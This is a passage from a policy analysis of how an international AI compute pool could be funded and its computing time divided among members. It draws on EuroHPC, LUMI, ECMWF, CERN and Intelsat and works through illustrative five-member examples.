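They could also cap A's payment at €300 million and leave the other payments unchanged. Nobody would subsidise A, but the pool would have only €800 million to spend. That might be too little for a pool that needs a minimum number of chips for a training run.

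### Payment by use

Another approach is to charge members for what they use. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, published by the American legal site Lawfare, gives two examples. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) sets contributions by the tonnage of each country's merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization by each member's share of trade. Curl likes these scales because the countries that benefit most pay most. Tonnage is an imperfect measure of benefit, though. Foreign shipowners register many ships in Panama and Liberia, so these countries are among the IMO's largest payers.

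Intelsat's system was closer to what a compute pool would need. Under the operating agreement that took effect in 1973, each participant's investment share was based on its share of all traffic on the satellites, and Intelsat adjusted the shares as traffic changed. Participants earned a return on their capital, so heavy users invested more and received more in return.

Suppose C has a strong AI industry, and A, B, C, D and E use 40, 15, 35, 9 and 1 per cent of the hours respectively. C then pays €350 million, more than twice its bill under the income scale, and E pays €10 million.

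Most of a pool's costs are fixed. If C moved half its jobs to a commercial provider, its bill would fall to about €212 million. The pool would cost almost as much as before, so everyone else's bill would rise by 21 per cent. A's bill would then be €485 million, which would give it a reason to move some of its own jobs.

Members can limit this by charging for the chips according to income and for everything else according to use. The table compares the results, in millions of euros a year.

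| Member | Equal shares | Income | Income, 30% ceiling | Use | Chips by income, the rest by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 500 | 300 | 400 | 460 |
| B | 200 | 250 | 300 | 150 | 210 |
| C | 200 | 150 | 240 | 350 | 230 |
| D | 200 | 70 | 112 | 90 | 78 |
| E | 200 | 30 | 48 | 10 | 22 |

Forethought models its proposed international AGI project on Intelsat, but with fixed shares instead of shares that follow use. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them, each investing in proportion to its share. Other countries and companies could buy another 23 per cent in stages, and the remaining 10 per cent would be reserved for countries in good standing. The United States would therefore pay 78 per cent of the cost until the first outsiders bought in. Once all the equity on offer had been sold, it would still pay 58 per cent, assuming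 that the countries with the reserved tenth got it free. The American government might well ask why it needed partners if it had to pay that much for 52 per cent of the votes.

### Matched funding

EuroHPC's rules, all in force, set a maximum for the EU's share of each machine and leave the rest to others.

| Type of machine | Most the EU will pay | Who pays the rest |
|---|---|---|
| High-end supercomputer | 50% of purchase and running costs | The host state, or a group of states that host it together |
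| Mid-range supercomputer | 35% of purchase and running costs | The host state or group |
| Industrial-grade supercomputer | 35% of purchase costs | A private consortium |
| AI gigafactory | 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure | States at least match the EU; a private consortium pays the remainder and all running costs |

A high-end machine can perform at least 10^18 calculations a second, and a mid-range one has at least a tenth of a high-end machine's performance. A 2024 amendment allowed the EU to pay up to half the purchase cost of AI supercomputers as well, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council validates position on use of supercomputers for development of AI*.

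For a gigafactory with €4 billion of computing infrastructure, the EU could pay up to €680 million. If it paid that much, one or more states would have to contribute at least as much, leaving up to €2.64 billion plus the electricity bill for the consortium. Under the 2026 amendment by the Council of the European Union, the EU can instead promise to buy access time worth the same amount. That would help the consortium borrow, but the consortium would still have to find the money to build.

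Matching requirements draw in national money that might otherwise have gone elsewhere. The same amendment raised the EU's maximum contribution to EuroHPC from €3.08 billion to €4.12 billion, and the participating states must at least match it.

Matching also favours states that can afford their share. Suppose the five members set up a common fund, with contributions set by the income scale, that covers 35 per cent of any €1 billion machine. The host has to pay the other €650 million, which is 0.013 per cent of A's yearly income and 0.22 per cent of E's. A could easily apply, but E would struggle to, and would still pay €10.5 million towards A's machine.

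EuroHPC has ways to reduce this problem. Several states can host a machine together and split the national share. A state that hosts a high-end or mid-range machine normally has to wait five years before it can compete for the next generation. Governments may also use some EU grants, including regional development money, as their national contribution to a gigafactory. They could also use the EU's pandemic recovery fund, but only if they transferred the money to EuroHPC by 31 August 2026.

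Matched funding also depends on how quickly the slowest government can provide its share. Member states had to commit their share of a gigafactory's funding before the call opened, but Virkkunen said the deadline was delayed because of a lack of ready money. Governments can apparently commit funds well before the cash is available.

### Voluntary pledges

Under a pledge system, each member decides what to contribute instead of following a formula. Pledges are quick to arrange and need no ratification, so they suit a loose network such as ICAIN. A pool based on Macron's call for countries to combine their existing capacity would presumably start with pledges too.

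The risk is that members can withdraw. Curl reports that voluntary money makes up over 75 per cent of the World Health Organization's budget and 95 per cent of the International Organization for Migration's budget for 2024. Curl also reports that some observers thought the WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's contributions, though this would be hard to prove.

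Suppose everyone in the five-member pool pledges what they would owe under the income scale, and A then halves its pledge. The pool loses €250 million, as much as C, D and E contribute together. A could influence the pool's decisions just by threatening such a cut.

### Contributions in kind

Members may want to contribute chips, land, power, staff or computing time instead of cash. Someone then has to put a price on these contributions, and each euro credited to a member leaves the pool with one euro less in cash unless other members make up the difference.

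EuroHPC bases the value of contributions on cost, and the running costs that a host bears for a machine count as a contribution from the host's state. The host calculates these costs using its usual accounting practices and the accounting standards that apply to it. An independent auditor, whom the contributor may choose, certifies the figures. If doubts remain, EuroHPC can check the valuation method and, as a last step, audit it. Each state reports the value of its contributions by 31 January of the following year.

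This system is good at catching invented costs, but a real cost can also be more than the contribution is worth. Suppose D supplies 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity at €150 per megawatt-hour, while the pool could buy it elsewhere for €60. If contributions are valued at cost, D gets €7.5 million of credit for electricity the pool could have bought for €3 million.

A new pool could agree unit values in advance, such as a price for a megawatt-hour, for a month of an engineer's time and for an hour on a reference chip. An hour on any other chip would be valued by that chip's speed on a standard set of AI tasks, relative to the reference chip. The members would have to update the list at least once a year. With a fixed price for electricity, a member whose power is expensive would have no reason to contribute it, and a member with cheap power could earn more credit than the power cost it.

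Chips are the hardest item to price because they lose value quickly. If a chip loses 30 per cent of its remaining value each year, it is worth 70 per cent of its purchase price after one year, 49 per cent after two and 34 per cent after three. Suppose C offers 10,000 chips that it bought three years ago for €300 million. They would cover two years of C's bill under the income scale if valued at the purchase price, but only about eight months at their depreciated value of €103 million.

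The 30 per cent rate is an assumption, and other methods give different values. If C wrote its chips off evenly over four years, the average life that Petropoulos and colleagues assume, they would be worth €75 million. Over three years they would be worth nothing, and over six years €150 million. A pool that relied on members' own accounts could assign all these values to identical chips, so it needs one ageing rule for everyone.

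The same rule would help set an entry fee. ECMWF charges new members a one-off contribution, which its council sets and recalculates each year until the country joins. The new member can spread the payment over five years. Suppose a sixth state with an income of €1,000 billion joins the illustrative pool two years after the chips were bought. Its income share would be one eleventh, so a fair charge for the chips would be about €107 million, compared with €218 million at the original price.

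EuroHPC also has to value its machines when it gives them up. A host can take over a high-end machine after five years at the earliest, and pays EuroHPC the remaining value in cash. If a private consortium takes over the EU's part of a gigafactory, the EU receives the remaining value as access time. A €680 million share that lost 30 per cent of its remaining value each year would be worth about €114 million after five years. The number of access hours this would buy depends on the hourly price, which would have to be set in each gigafactory's hosting agreement.

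States can lend EuroHPC time on their supercomputers, AI factories or gigafactories, mainly for start-ups and smaller companies, but those hours do not count towards the contributions the states owe. If they did, a government could meet its obligations with hours that its own users didn't want.

### What the host should pay

The host state gets construction jobs, skilled staff, taxes and physical control of the machine, so many would expect it to pay extra. EuroHPC's rules already require the host state or group to pay at least half the cost of a high-end machine and 65 per cent of a mid-range one. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that countries with computing sites could finance their own infrastructure.

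If B hosted the five-member pool and paid a premium of 10 per cent of the yearly cost, the members would divide the other €900 million in proportion to income. B's bill would rise from €250 million to €325 million, and every other member's would fall by a tenth. B might still think hosting a good deal, though it would also have to find land and grid capacity that its own companies may want.

A premium can also lead the pool to put its machines in the wrong place. Suppose that power costs the pool €150 million a year in B and would cost 40 per cent less in E. Moving the machines to E would save €60 million a year, twice E's whole contribution under the income scale, but E might refuse them if hosting added €100 million to its bill. EuroHPC considers total cost when it chooses a host, but it also requires proof that the state will cover its share, so a poor country with cheap electricity would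 need partners. A new pool might do better to choose the cheapest secure site first and then negotiate a premium that the host can afford.

### Contracts for the countries that pay

Governments often want their contributions to come back as contracts for their companies. The best-known rule for this is in the European Space Agency (ESA) convention, which defines a return coefficient as a country's share of the agency's contracts divided by its share of the contributions. ESA gives more weight to technologically interesting contracts and aims for a coefficient of 1 for every member.

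Critics say that this practice splits work among too many countries, duplicates factories and favours companies because of where they are based. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended phasing it out. Supporters reply that governments choose how much to put into many ESA programmes and would put in less without the contracts. Both sides could be right, in which case the practice gives ESA a larger budget but makes each euro buy less.

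CERN uses a milder version. It rates each country as "well balanced" or "poorly balanced" according to its industrial return, and some of the poorly balanced ones qualify for limited tendering, which restricts who can compete. Returns remain uneven under this system. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* rates 12 countries as well balanced for supply contracts between March 2026 and February 2027 and 24 as poorly balanced. France and Switzerland, which host the laboratory, are rated well balanced, while Germany, its largest contributor, is rated poorly balanced.

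ECMWF, by contrast, forbids discrimination between nationals of its member states when it awards contracts. It normally buys by competitive tender and weighs price against running costs and technical quality.

An AI pool could hardly guarantee a fair return, because most of its money would go to companies outside the member countries. In the five-member example, €600 million of the yearly €1 billion pays for chips, which would probably come from an American company. If B hosts the site, its companies might win €300 million of the remaining €400 million, with €60 million going to companies in A and €40 million to companies in C. Counting only contracts inside the pool, B's coefficient would be 3, A's 0.3 and C's 0.67, while D and E would get nothing. Raising A's coefficient to just 0.8 would mean moving another €100 million of work there every year. The obvious way is to build a second site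 in A, but that would split up chips that work best together.

The 2026 amendment allows EuroHPC to negotiate framework contracts that all the gigafactories could use to buy advanced AI processors. A large joint order might get members a better price or earlier delivery, which would probably be worth more to them than a return rule.

### Testing the Lawfare primer

Curl's primer is the fullest treatment so far of how to fund an international AI organisation. He reviewed the budgets of 20 existing organisations, from $10 million a year for the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, to $3 billion for the International Space Station. He then used them to estimate what an AI organisation would cost each year:

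| Function | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million |
| Coordinating policy | $50–500 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million–$1 billion |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion |
| Sharing benefits | $1–10 billion |

A compute pool for researchers would fit comfortably within the joint research range, with the illustrative pool near the bottom, but projects aimed at the frontier would not. The laboratory that Petropoulos and colleagues propose would cost €10–12 billion a year, and Leicht's estimate of $500 billion over four years is more than twelve times the top of the range. Curl warns that existing budgets are imperfect proxies, and he doubts that governments could match the private sector's spending on compute. Existing budgets are especially poor proxies for frontier chips. CERN's total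 contributions rose by less than 1 per cent between 2024 and 2026, while Pilz and colleagues found that the price of the leading AI supercomputer was doubling every year.

His principles for raising the money are sounder, though they need some changes. He wants each country's contribution to reflect how much it benefits, and suggests that a joint research body could charge by the number of researchers or published papers from each country. At CERN, his example, Germans make up 9.3 per cent of personnel and Italians 16.1 per cent. On the 2024 budget, Germany would have paid about CHF 114 million instead of CHF 258 million, and Italy, with a smaller economy, would have paid about CHF 197 million.

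Such a scale would discourage countries from sending researchers, as Curl partly concedes by calling for a cap on contributions and hiring on merit to prevent gaming. A compute pool doesn't need the proxy, because it can count the hours each member uses. The objection about fixed costs is stronger, and it applies to any scale based on use.

Curl also says that core functions should survive the loss of every voluntary contribution. Whether a compute pool could meet this test depends on which functions count as core. If members' compulsory payments covered power and staff while voluntary pledges paid for chips, a pool that lost every pledge could run only until its chips wore out. The compulsory budget should therefore cover replacement chips, and pledges could pay for extra capacity.

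He recommends formal rules for conditional gifts, and borrows three from the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas: a minimum number of donors per project, a cap on any one donor's share, and a list of acceptable conditions. These would be useful if, say, A offered chips on condition that only its defence ministry used them. EuroHPC already allows a strong form of earmarking, in which each state can veto the use of its own money for research applicants in its territory who do not fit its national priorities.

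Another of his principles, flexible payment plans backed by penalties, matters most when a member falls into arrears.

Finally, Curl wants the organisation to earn some of its own income. The International Organization for Standardization gets nearly a third of its revenue from royalties on standards. He calculates that an AI body could raise about $10 million a year by auditing AI companies, or roughly 1 per cent of the illustrative pool's costs. Renting out spare capacity, as Petropoulos and colleagues propose, could bring in much more. If the five members sold a tenth of their hours at cost, they would earn €100 million, as much as D and E pay together under the income scale. They could not rely on that income, because customers will pay less for the hours as the chips age.

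## How computing time is divided among members

Once the members have agreed who pays what, they need a rule for turning contributions into entitlements, meaning the access time each member may claim, whether or not it uses it. The obvious rule is to give each member a share of the time equal to its share of the cost. ECMWF gives its smaller members more than that, and some people would go further by giving extra time to poorer countries.

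### Time in proportion to money

Under a purely proportional rule, a member that pays 7 per cent of the cost may use 7 per cent of the machine's time. EuroHPC works this way. The EU's share of the time is proportional to its share of the cost, and the host states divide the rest.

The best-documented case is LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, that EuroHPC and eleven countries paid for together. According to LUMI's *Resource allocation*, EuroHPC gets half of the machine's time and the countries split the other half in proportion to their contributions. Belgium's federal government and three regions together contributed €15.5 million, and *Getting Access to LUMI* (2026), a course page for Belgian users, gives the country's share as about 7.4 per cent. This is close to Belgium's portion of the total budget, which was just over €202 million.

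LUMI's successor, LUMI-AI, will start operating in the second half of 2027 with six countries. *European flagship supercomputer* (Ory, 2025) lists each contributor's payment to the LUMI AI Factory, the programme that includes the new machine. The last two columns of the table below are calculations that assume computing time is divided in exact proportion to these payments.

| Contributor | Payment (€ million) | Share (%) | Equivalent days of the whole machine per year |
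|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 306.4 | 50.0 | 182.5 |
| Finland | 250.0 | 40.8 | 148.9 |
| Norway | 20.4 | 3.3 | 12.2 |
| Czechia | 11.0 | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| Denmark | 10.0 | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| Poland | 10.0 | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| Estonia | 5.0 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

Norway's figure agrees with the share of just over 3 per cent given in *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026) by Sigma2, the Norwegian computing agency. The other countries' time could differ a little from the table, because the budget pays for a service centre and an experimental quantum computer as well as the €387.8 million contract for LUMI-AI itself.

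Sigma2 expects Norway's 3 per cent share of LUMI-AI, about twelve days a year on the whole machine, to give the country more computing power and storage than all of Olivia, its most powerful supercomputer. On the existing LUMI, each country has a share of time. Manninen (2022) explained in *The pan-European supercomputer of the North* that no country has dedicated hardware and that an ordinary job can use up to half of the nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine. If LUMI-AI keeps this policy, Norway could run one job on half of the machine for 24 days. If Norway instead had 3 per cent of the chips all year, it could never train a model that needed more than that.

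The proportional rule gives more time to members willing to pay more, regardless of their size or need. Poland gets twice as much time as Estonia, although Poland's economy is about twenty times as large. Finland controls 41 per cent of the machine, and its researchers can also compete for time in the EU's half.

### ECMWF's mixed formula

Under ECMWF's current *Guidelines on distribution of computer resources* (2025), up to 10 per cent of the members' computing time goes to "special projects", research that several countries are likely to find useful. ECMWF divides 35 per cent of the remainder equally among the member states and 65 per cent in proportion to their financial contributions.

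Those percentages come from a text that ECMWF's council last amended in December 2024. In December 2025 the council amended the separate rules on applying for project time and renamed special projects "EMI R&D projects", after the European Meteorological Infrastructure. ECMWF's *Guidelines for the handling of applications from Member States for computer time* (2026) contain no new percentages, so the 35/65 split appears to still apply.

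A pool could write the same rule as

s = (1 − r)[e/n + (1 − e)c]

where

- s is one member's entitlement, as a fraction of the machine's time
- r is the common reserve, the fraction held back before the members divide the rest
- e is the fraction of the remainder that the members divide equally
- n is the number of members
- c is the member's contribution share, the fraction of the total cost that it pays

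In the illustrative five-member pool, the income scale gives A, B, C, D and E contribution shares of 50, 25, 15, 7 and 3 per cent. If the pool reserves 10 per cent of the machine (r = 0.10) and divides 35 per cent of the remainder equally, as ECMWF does (e = 0.35), each member gets 7 per cent of the remainder from the equal part. The other 65 per cent is divided by contribution share, which gives E another 1.95 per cent. E's total is 8.95 per cent of the remainder, or 8.1 per cent of the machine. The table shows every member's entitlement, in per cent of the machine, for five values of e.

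| Member | Share of cost | e = 0 (purely proportional) | e = 0.2 | e = 0.35 (ECMWF) | e = 0.5 | e = 1 (all equal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45.0 | 39.6 | 35.6 | 31.5 | 18.0 |
| B | 25 | 22.5 | 21.6 | 20.9 | 20.3 | 18.0 |
| C | 15 | 13.5 | 14.4 | 15.1 | 15.8 | 18.0 |
| D | 7 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 10.4 | 12.2 | 18.0 |
| E | 3 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 8.1 | 10.4 | 18.0 |

Raising e takes time from every member that pays more than 1/n of the cost, here 20 per cent, and gives it to those that pay less. Each increase of 0.1 lowers A's share by 2.7 percentage points and B's by 0.45, and raises C's by 0.45, D's by 1.2 and E's by 1.5. The shares of B and C change little, so the argument over e will mostly be between A and the two smallest members, D and E.

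If the pool's €2.4 billion buys 60,000 chips that run for 90 per cent of the year, they supply about 473 million GPU-hours a year. A training run on 10,000 chips for thirty days uses 7.2 million. Under the proportional rule E gets 12.8 million GPU-hours, enough for one such run. Under ECMWF's formula it gets 38 million, enough for five.

A pays for half of the pool but can claim only 35.6 per cent of its hours. If A built its own machine at the same cost per hour, the same money would buy hours equal to 50 per cent of the pool. For A to do as well by joining, the pool must supply hours at least 29 per cent more cheaply than A could alone, or give A something else of value, such as a share of the reserve or a common model.

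ECMWF's large contributors accept similar terms, but the formula applies to much less of their machine. The guidelines set aside at least 25 per cent of the supercomputer for member states, and the centre uses most of the rest to make the forecast they all share. If the five-member pool applied the formula to a quarter of its machine, A would lose 2.4 points to the equal part instead of 9.5. Founders who copy the 35 per cent equal part without a common product like the forecast would be asking their largest member to give up much more than ECMWF does.

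Even so, the equal part gives ECMWF's smallest members a lot of computing time. ECMWF's *Special Project application* lists 3,850 million billing units for special projects in 2025. If that was the full 10 per cent, the members had 38.5 billion units in all, and the equal part gave each of the 23 about 527 million. That is equivalent to about 3,100 processor cores running all year, in addition to any time a country receives for its financial contribution.

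### How large the common reserve should be

Existing bodies hold back different amounts. The common pool of the ML Cloud, an AI cluster in Tübingen, equals 5 per cent of what its institutions invested, according to ML Cloud's *Accounting*. ECMWF's limit is 10 per cent of the members' time, and it keeps a fifth of that for late applicants and projects that use up their allocation. Williams (2026), in *Request for additional resources in the current year*, asked for six million more units for a Dutch project that had done so in two-thirds of the year.

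On a machine like LUMI, the EU's half works much like a reserve, because researchers from many countries compete for it on merit. The tentative plans in Manninen (2020), *The European leadership-class supercomputer of the North*, also included a "Director's share" for urgent computing.

A reserve has to be large enough for the biggest project it is meant to support. In the 60,000-chip example, a 10 per cent reserve is 47 million GPU-hours, enough for six training runs of the size above. A 2 per cent reserve would cover only one and leave about 2 million GPU-hours for emergencies.

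A bigger reserve can leave small members worse off, though, because they lose guaranteed hours and may win few back if the reserve goes to the strongest applications. If A's researchers won 60 per cent of the reserve and E's won 1 per cent, raising the reserve from 10 to 30 per cent of the machine would increase A's share of total time from 41.6 to 45.7 per cent and reduce E's from 8.2 to 6.6 per cent. How the pool chooses projects therefore matters as much to E as the size of the reserve.

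If the members want to train a common model, they need to set aside much more than 10 per cent. When ECMWF bought GPUs for machine learning in 2024, it kept half for itself, gave member states a quarter for their own use, and gave them the last quarter for a joint machine-learning pilot project. An AI pool with similar aims could start from that split, which leaves three-quarters of the chips for shared work.

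### When members do not use their time

A member's entitlement is the computing time it may claim, which can be more than it needs. Suppose the five-member pool has 100 units of time a year, keeps 10 in reserve and divides the other 90 using ECMWF's formula. A wants 60 units, B 20, C 10, D 5 and E 2. Every member except A wants less than its entitlement, so 17.45 units go unused unless someone else takes them. At €1 billion a year for 100 units, the unused time would cost about €175 million.

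If the pool gives idle time to any member that asks, A's use rises from 35.6 to 53 units. A then uses slightly more of the machine than it pays for, and E uses less than the 2.7 units it would have had under the proportional rule. Small members lose the advantage the formula gives them because they can't use the extra time.

This might still be the best use of the machine, since idle time benefits no member. But E's parliament will ask what E gets in return, and there are four main answers.

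| Rule | What E gets for its 6.1 unused units | What happens to A |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeiture | Nothing | It gets extra time only if the pool chooses to give it some |
| Carry-over | 6.1 extra units next year | It may use the idle time now but faces more competition next year |
| Lending | About 8.7 units next year, allowing for the chips' lost value | It uses 53 units now and repays the others later |
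| Sale at cost | About €61 million | It uses 53 units for an extra €175 million |

Under ECMWF's guidelines, members forfeit unused time to the centre, which always has forecasting and research work to run. A pool without a common product could add the forfeited units to its reserve, which would grow from 10 to 27 units in this example. However, members may run pointless jobs to avoid losing their time.

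If members can carry unused hours forward, they have no reason to waste them, but they may be owed more time than the machine can provide. If the four smaller members carried all 17.45 units forward, members would have claims to about 107 units the following year, when only 90 are available to them. A cap on how much each member can carry, and an expiry date, would keep this manageable.

Lending suits members whose demand peaks at different times. The lender should get back more hours than it lent, because the chips will be older. If they lose 30 per cent of their value each year, as in the earlier valuation example, it would be fair for the borrower to return 1.43 units for each unit borrowed. Member A would then owe almost 25 of its 35.6 units the next year, leaving it only 10.6 when it wants 60. A can't return what it borrowed if it needs more than its entitlement every year.

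Selling spare time gives E the clearest return, but that return may be too generous. E pays the pool €30 million a year and could sell its 6.1 spare units for twice that, so it would profit from a computer it barely uses. A would pay €675 million in all for 53 per cent of the machine. ECMWF avoids this problem because it does not charge its members for computing time, so the time has no internal price.

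A pool could instead let each member sell only the time it would have had under the proportional rule. E could then sell 0.7 units, worth €7 million, and the other 5.4 would go to the common reserve. Members could use the equal part for computing but could not sell it for cash. The pool would also have to check outside buyers, because a sale to one could breach an American chip licence.

Whichever rule the members choose, they need to find unused time early enough to reassign it. Since the December 2025 amendment, ECMWF contacts projects that will have a lot of unused time by 30 June, asks them to release it, and offers it to projects that are running short. Under the early plans for LUMI, most projects were expected to have used half their allocation by their midpoint. An AI pool could set a similar date every quarter. EuroHPC's 2026 rules are looser, because the Council of the European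 Union left it to states to offer their spare time.

Pools also have to decide how unevenly members can use their time during the year. ECMWF divides each member's allocation into twelve monthly parts and expects steady use. When demand is very heavy, it can limit a member to twice its monthly part. That works for weather services, which run similar jobs every day, but could be a nuisance in an AI pool. Under the same limit, E could use at most 16 per cent of the 60,000 chips, or just under 10,000, in a month. Without it, E could use half of the machine for about two months and train a larger model. Small members gain more than large ones from concentrating their time, so they have good reason to oppose a strict monthly limit.

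### Shares based on need

Neither rule depends on how badly a country needs the time. ECMWF's equal part helps small countries, including rich ones, because a rich state with five million people gets the same amount as a poor one with a hundred million.

The arguments for dividing computing time by need come mostly from a wider literature on sharing the benefits of AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three motives. The first is faster growth in poorer countries. The second is technological self-determination, meaning that countries can shape AI and do not depend entirely on foreign systems. The third is geopolitical, since a leading state may share AI to win partners or to get others to accept safety rules.

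They count computing power among the resources that countries could share, and also discuss access to finished AI systems and a share of the financial proceeds. They use the World Bank's definition of low- and middle-income countries, which is a national income of $14,005 or less per person in 2023 (about €13,000).

A pool could use that line to add a need term to the formula:

s = (1 − r)[e/n + qw + (1 − e − q)c]

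Here q is the fraction of the remainder that goes to members below the line, and w is one member's share of that portion, for example its share of those members' total population. For members above the line, w is zero. This formula is illustrative, and no existing pool uses it.

If D has 70 million people and E has 60 million, their incomes are €10,000 and €5,000 per person. The other three members are above the line. With q = 0.10 and the other values unchanged, members A to E are entitled to 31.1, 18.7, 13.7, 14.6 and 11.9 per cent of the computing time. E pays 3 per cent of the cost and gets about four times that share of the time. C pays more than twice as much as D but gets less time.

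A country that reaches the income line loses all of its need-based time at once. If D's income rose to €13,500 per person, it would lose nearly 5 per cent of the machine's time. The pool could avoid this by shrinking w gradually as a country approaches the line, or by fixing each country's status for several years.

A harder problem is that a country may be unable to use the time it is given. E already wants only 2 of its 8.1 units, so it would gain nothing from an entitlement of 11.9. Dennis and colleagues point out that even running AI systems requires hardware and reliable internet access, which many poorer countries lack. Training models also takes skilled engineers and data.

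If few people in E can use the machine, support staff might help more than extra computing hours. Each LUMI partner supplies one full-time expert to a joint support team, and an AI pool could pay for several such experts in D and E from its common budget. If E mainly wants AI for its schools and clinics, free use of a finished model may help it more than either staff or computing hours.

Dennis and colleagues list five objections to benefit sharing, and all of them bear on a compute pool:

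- It may be redundant because markets spread the technology anyway. They note that people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. That is a fair point about using models but a weaker one about training them.
- The countries involved may have interests too different to reach a deal.
- It may spread dangerous capabilities.
- Leading states may block it for strategic reasons, such as the export controls that a pool's chips would come with.
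- Powerful states may use it to pressure weaker ones.

The last of these is a good argument for putting need into a formula. If A decided every year how many hours to give E, A could ask for something in return. A formula in the statutes would make that much harder, provided A couldn't change it alone.

### Payment, equality or need

The best argument for dividing time by payment is that the more a pool redistributes, the less reason each government has to put in extra money. Under the proportional rule with a 10 per cent reserve, a member that raises its contribution by 1 per cent of the pool's cost gets another 0.9 per cent of the machine's time. Under ECMWF's formula it gets only another 0.585 per cent. The incentive matters most for a pool that relies on voluntary contributions, as LUMI does. Where an income scale fixes every bill, members cannot choose to pay less, but a large one can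 still refuse to join.

Dividing computing time by payment poorly reflects members' other contributions, such as a site, a language, medical data or political support that helps the pool present itself as a broad coalition. The rule also makes no sense if members pay by use, as in Intelsat's system, because each member's use would set its contribution, which would then set how much it could use.

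Equal shares fit the idea that states join as equals, and they give every member enough time to do something useful. But the size of each share depends heavily on the number of members. Suppose a sixth state with an income of €1,000 billion joins the pool and the total cost stays the same. E's bill falls from €30 million to €27 million, but its entitlement falls from 8.1 to 6.8 per cent, because six members now share the equal part. Small members might therefore oppose enlargement, even though it gives the pool its legitimacy.

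An equal part also rewards states for joining as several members. If A could join as two members that each paid a quarter of the cost, their combined entitlement would rise from 35.6 to 39.8 per cent. The statutes should therefore give one equal part to each state, however many of its regions or agencies contribute.

Need has the strongest moral case as a basis for allocation, because an extra hour of computing probably does more good for a member with few alternatives. It is also the hardest basis to administer, and E already pays much less than A under the income scale because of need. Counting need again in the allocation may be justified, but A's government is likely to object.

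A donor could also buy time for E at the full price. To get 8.1 per cent of the machine under the proportional rule, E would need a contribution share of 8.95 per cent, or €89.5 million. E could pay its usual €30 million and a development agency the other €59.5 million. This would make the subsidy visible and keep the formula simple, but E would have no right to the money, and the donor could withdraw it at any time.

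A pool that only supplies computing hours should probably start close to the proportional rule, with an equal part just large enough for the smallest member to run a serious project. In the 60,000-chip example, setting e at around 0.2 would give E 27 million GPU-hours, enough for three of the training runs above, and lower A's share by 5.4 percentage points. A pool that mainly trains a common model can make the equal part larger, as ECMWF does, because it divides far fewer hours among members. Until poorer members have people who want computing time, staff and model access would help them most.

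### A common unit for different chips

All these percentages must be measured in a common unit. GPU-hours work well while a pool has one kind of chip, but most pools will soon have several.

The University of Kentucky's *SLURM Charges* lists what researchers are charged for an hour on different Nvidia chips. The rate is 2.1 units for the A100, launched in 2020, and 7.2 units for the newer H200, though the university is still reviewing the H200 rate. At these rates, one H200 hour costs as much as about 3.4 A100 hours.

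In a hypothetical pool with 10,000 chips of each type, D may claim 10.4 per cent of the GPU-hours. Those hours provide 4.7 per cent of the pool's computing power if they are all on A100s and 16.1 per cent if they are all on H200s. Whoever assigned the chips could therefore more than triple D's share of the computing power without changing its formal entitlement.

ECMWF measures use of ordinary processors in System Billing Units (SBUs). It charges each job P × N × T units, where N is the number of processor cores, T is the time in seconds and P is a fixed factor. It chose P so that one cluster delivers 117,602,602 units a day on a typical mix of ECMWF jobs. An hour on one core therefore uses about 19.1 units.

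The factor was lower on the centre's previous Cray supercomputer. *How to compute SBUs usage on ECMWF cca/ccb* (valcap74, 2017) gives a formula, copied from the centre's documentation, that works out at 16.1 units per core-hour. A million units covered about 62,000 core-hours on the old machine and covers about 52,000 on the new one. If ECMWF set both factors to reflect the work done, the two amounts represent roughly the same amount of work.

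But the SBU does not cover ECMWF's GPU clusters. The centre allocates its supercomputer, cloud service and GPU clusters separately, and members request time on the GPU clusters in another unit, the GBU. LUMI also gives each country a share of three separate budgets, for GPU-hours, processor core-hours and storage. According to its *Resource Accounting Policy*, the Czech supercomputing centre IT4Innovations has replaced a common unit, normalised core-hours, with node-hours counted separately for each cluster and type of node.

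Separate units for each type of chip avoid the need for a single conversion rate, which could not be right for every job. Suppose a new chip is three times as fast as the old one for training models and 1.5 times as fast for simulations, and the pool charges twice as many units per hour for it. Members that train models get 50 per cent more work for their units, while those that run simulations get 25 per cent less. Members would argue about which mix of jobs to base the rate on, because each would want the mix that reduced the units charged for its own work.

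*Energy-based Accounting Model for Heterogeneous Supercomputers* (2021) sets the charge for GPUs by the energy they use. In a pool with several generations of chips, this would undercharge for the newer ones, which do more work per unit of electricity, even though it might look more neutral. Members would queue for the new chips and leave the old ones idle.

A pool can avoid most of these arguments by giving each member its percentage share of every type of chip, so that D would get 10.4 per cent of the A100 hours and 10.4 per cent of the H200 hours. The pool still needs a common unit when hours move between chips or between years. If D still had a million unused A100 hours when the pool replaced its machines, the Kentucky rates would convert them into about 290,000 H200 hours, but without an agreed rate D would ask for a million.

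The members should agree how to measure the rate before they buy the chips, but set the figure only once the machine is running. LUMI's partners fixed their GPU-hour before they knew how its AMD chips would behave. Each chip turned out to work like two GPUs, so one GPU-hour on LUMI provides what most users would call two GPU-hours.

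## How projects are chosen and scheduled

In existing schemes, members mostly choose which projects use the hours they are entitled to, and the rules can be loose. Discoverer (2024), a Bulgarian supercomputer in the EuroHPC network, offers fast-track and commercial access as well as "discretionary access" from the chairman of the consortium behind it. A pool can leave its members that freedom, but its common reserve needs stricter rules because every member has contributed to it. EuroHPC has the most developed procedure for choosing projects, which it applies to the EU's share of the time on each machine.

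### One application through EuroHPC

A university group in Lisbon that wanted 100,000 node-hours on LUMI's GPU section would apply through EuroHPC's Regular Access track because of the request's size. A node-hour is one node running for an hour. In 2026 the track had deadlines on 30 March and 4 September.

The group is eligible because Portugal is an EU member state. It applies in the scientific stream, while companies and public administrations have separate streams. The group fills in an online form and attaches a project plan. In an earlier AI call, EuroHPC JU (2024), the joint undertaking that runs EuroHPC, warned that it would reject proposals that used an outdated plan template.

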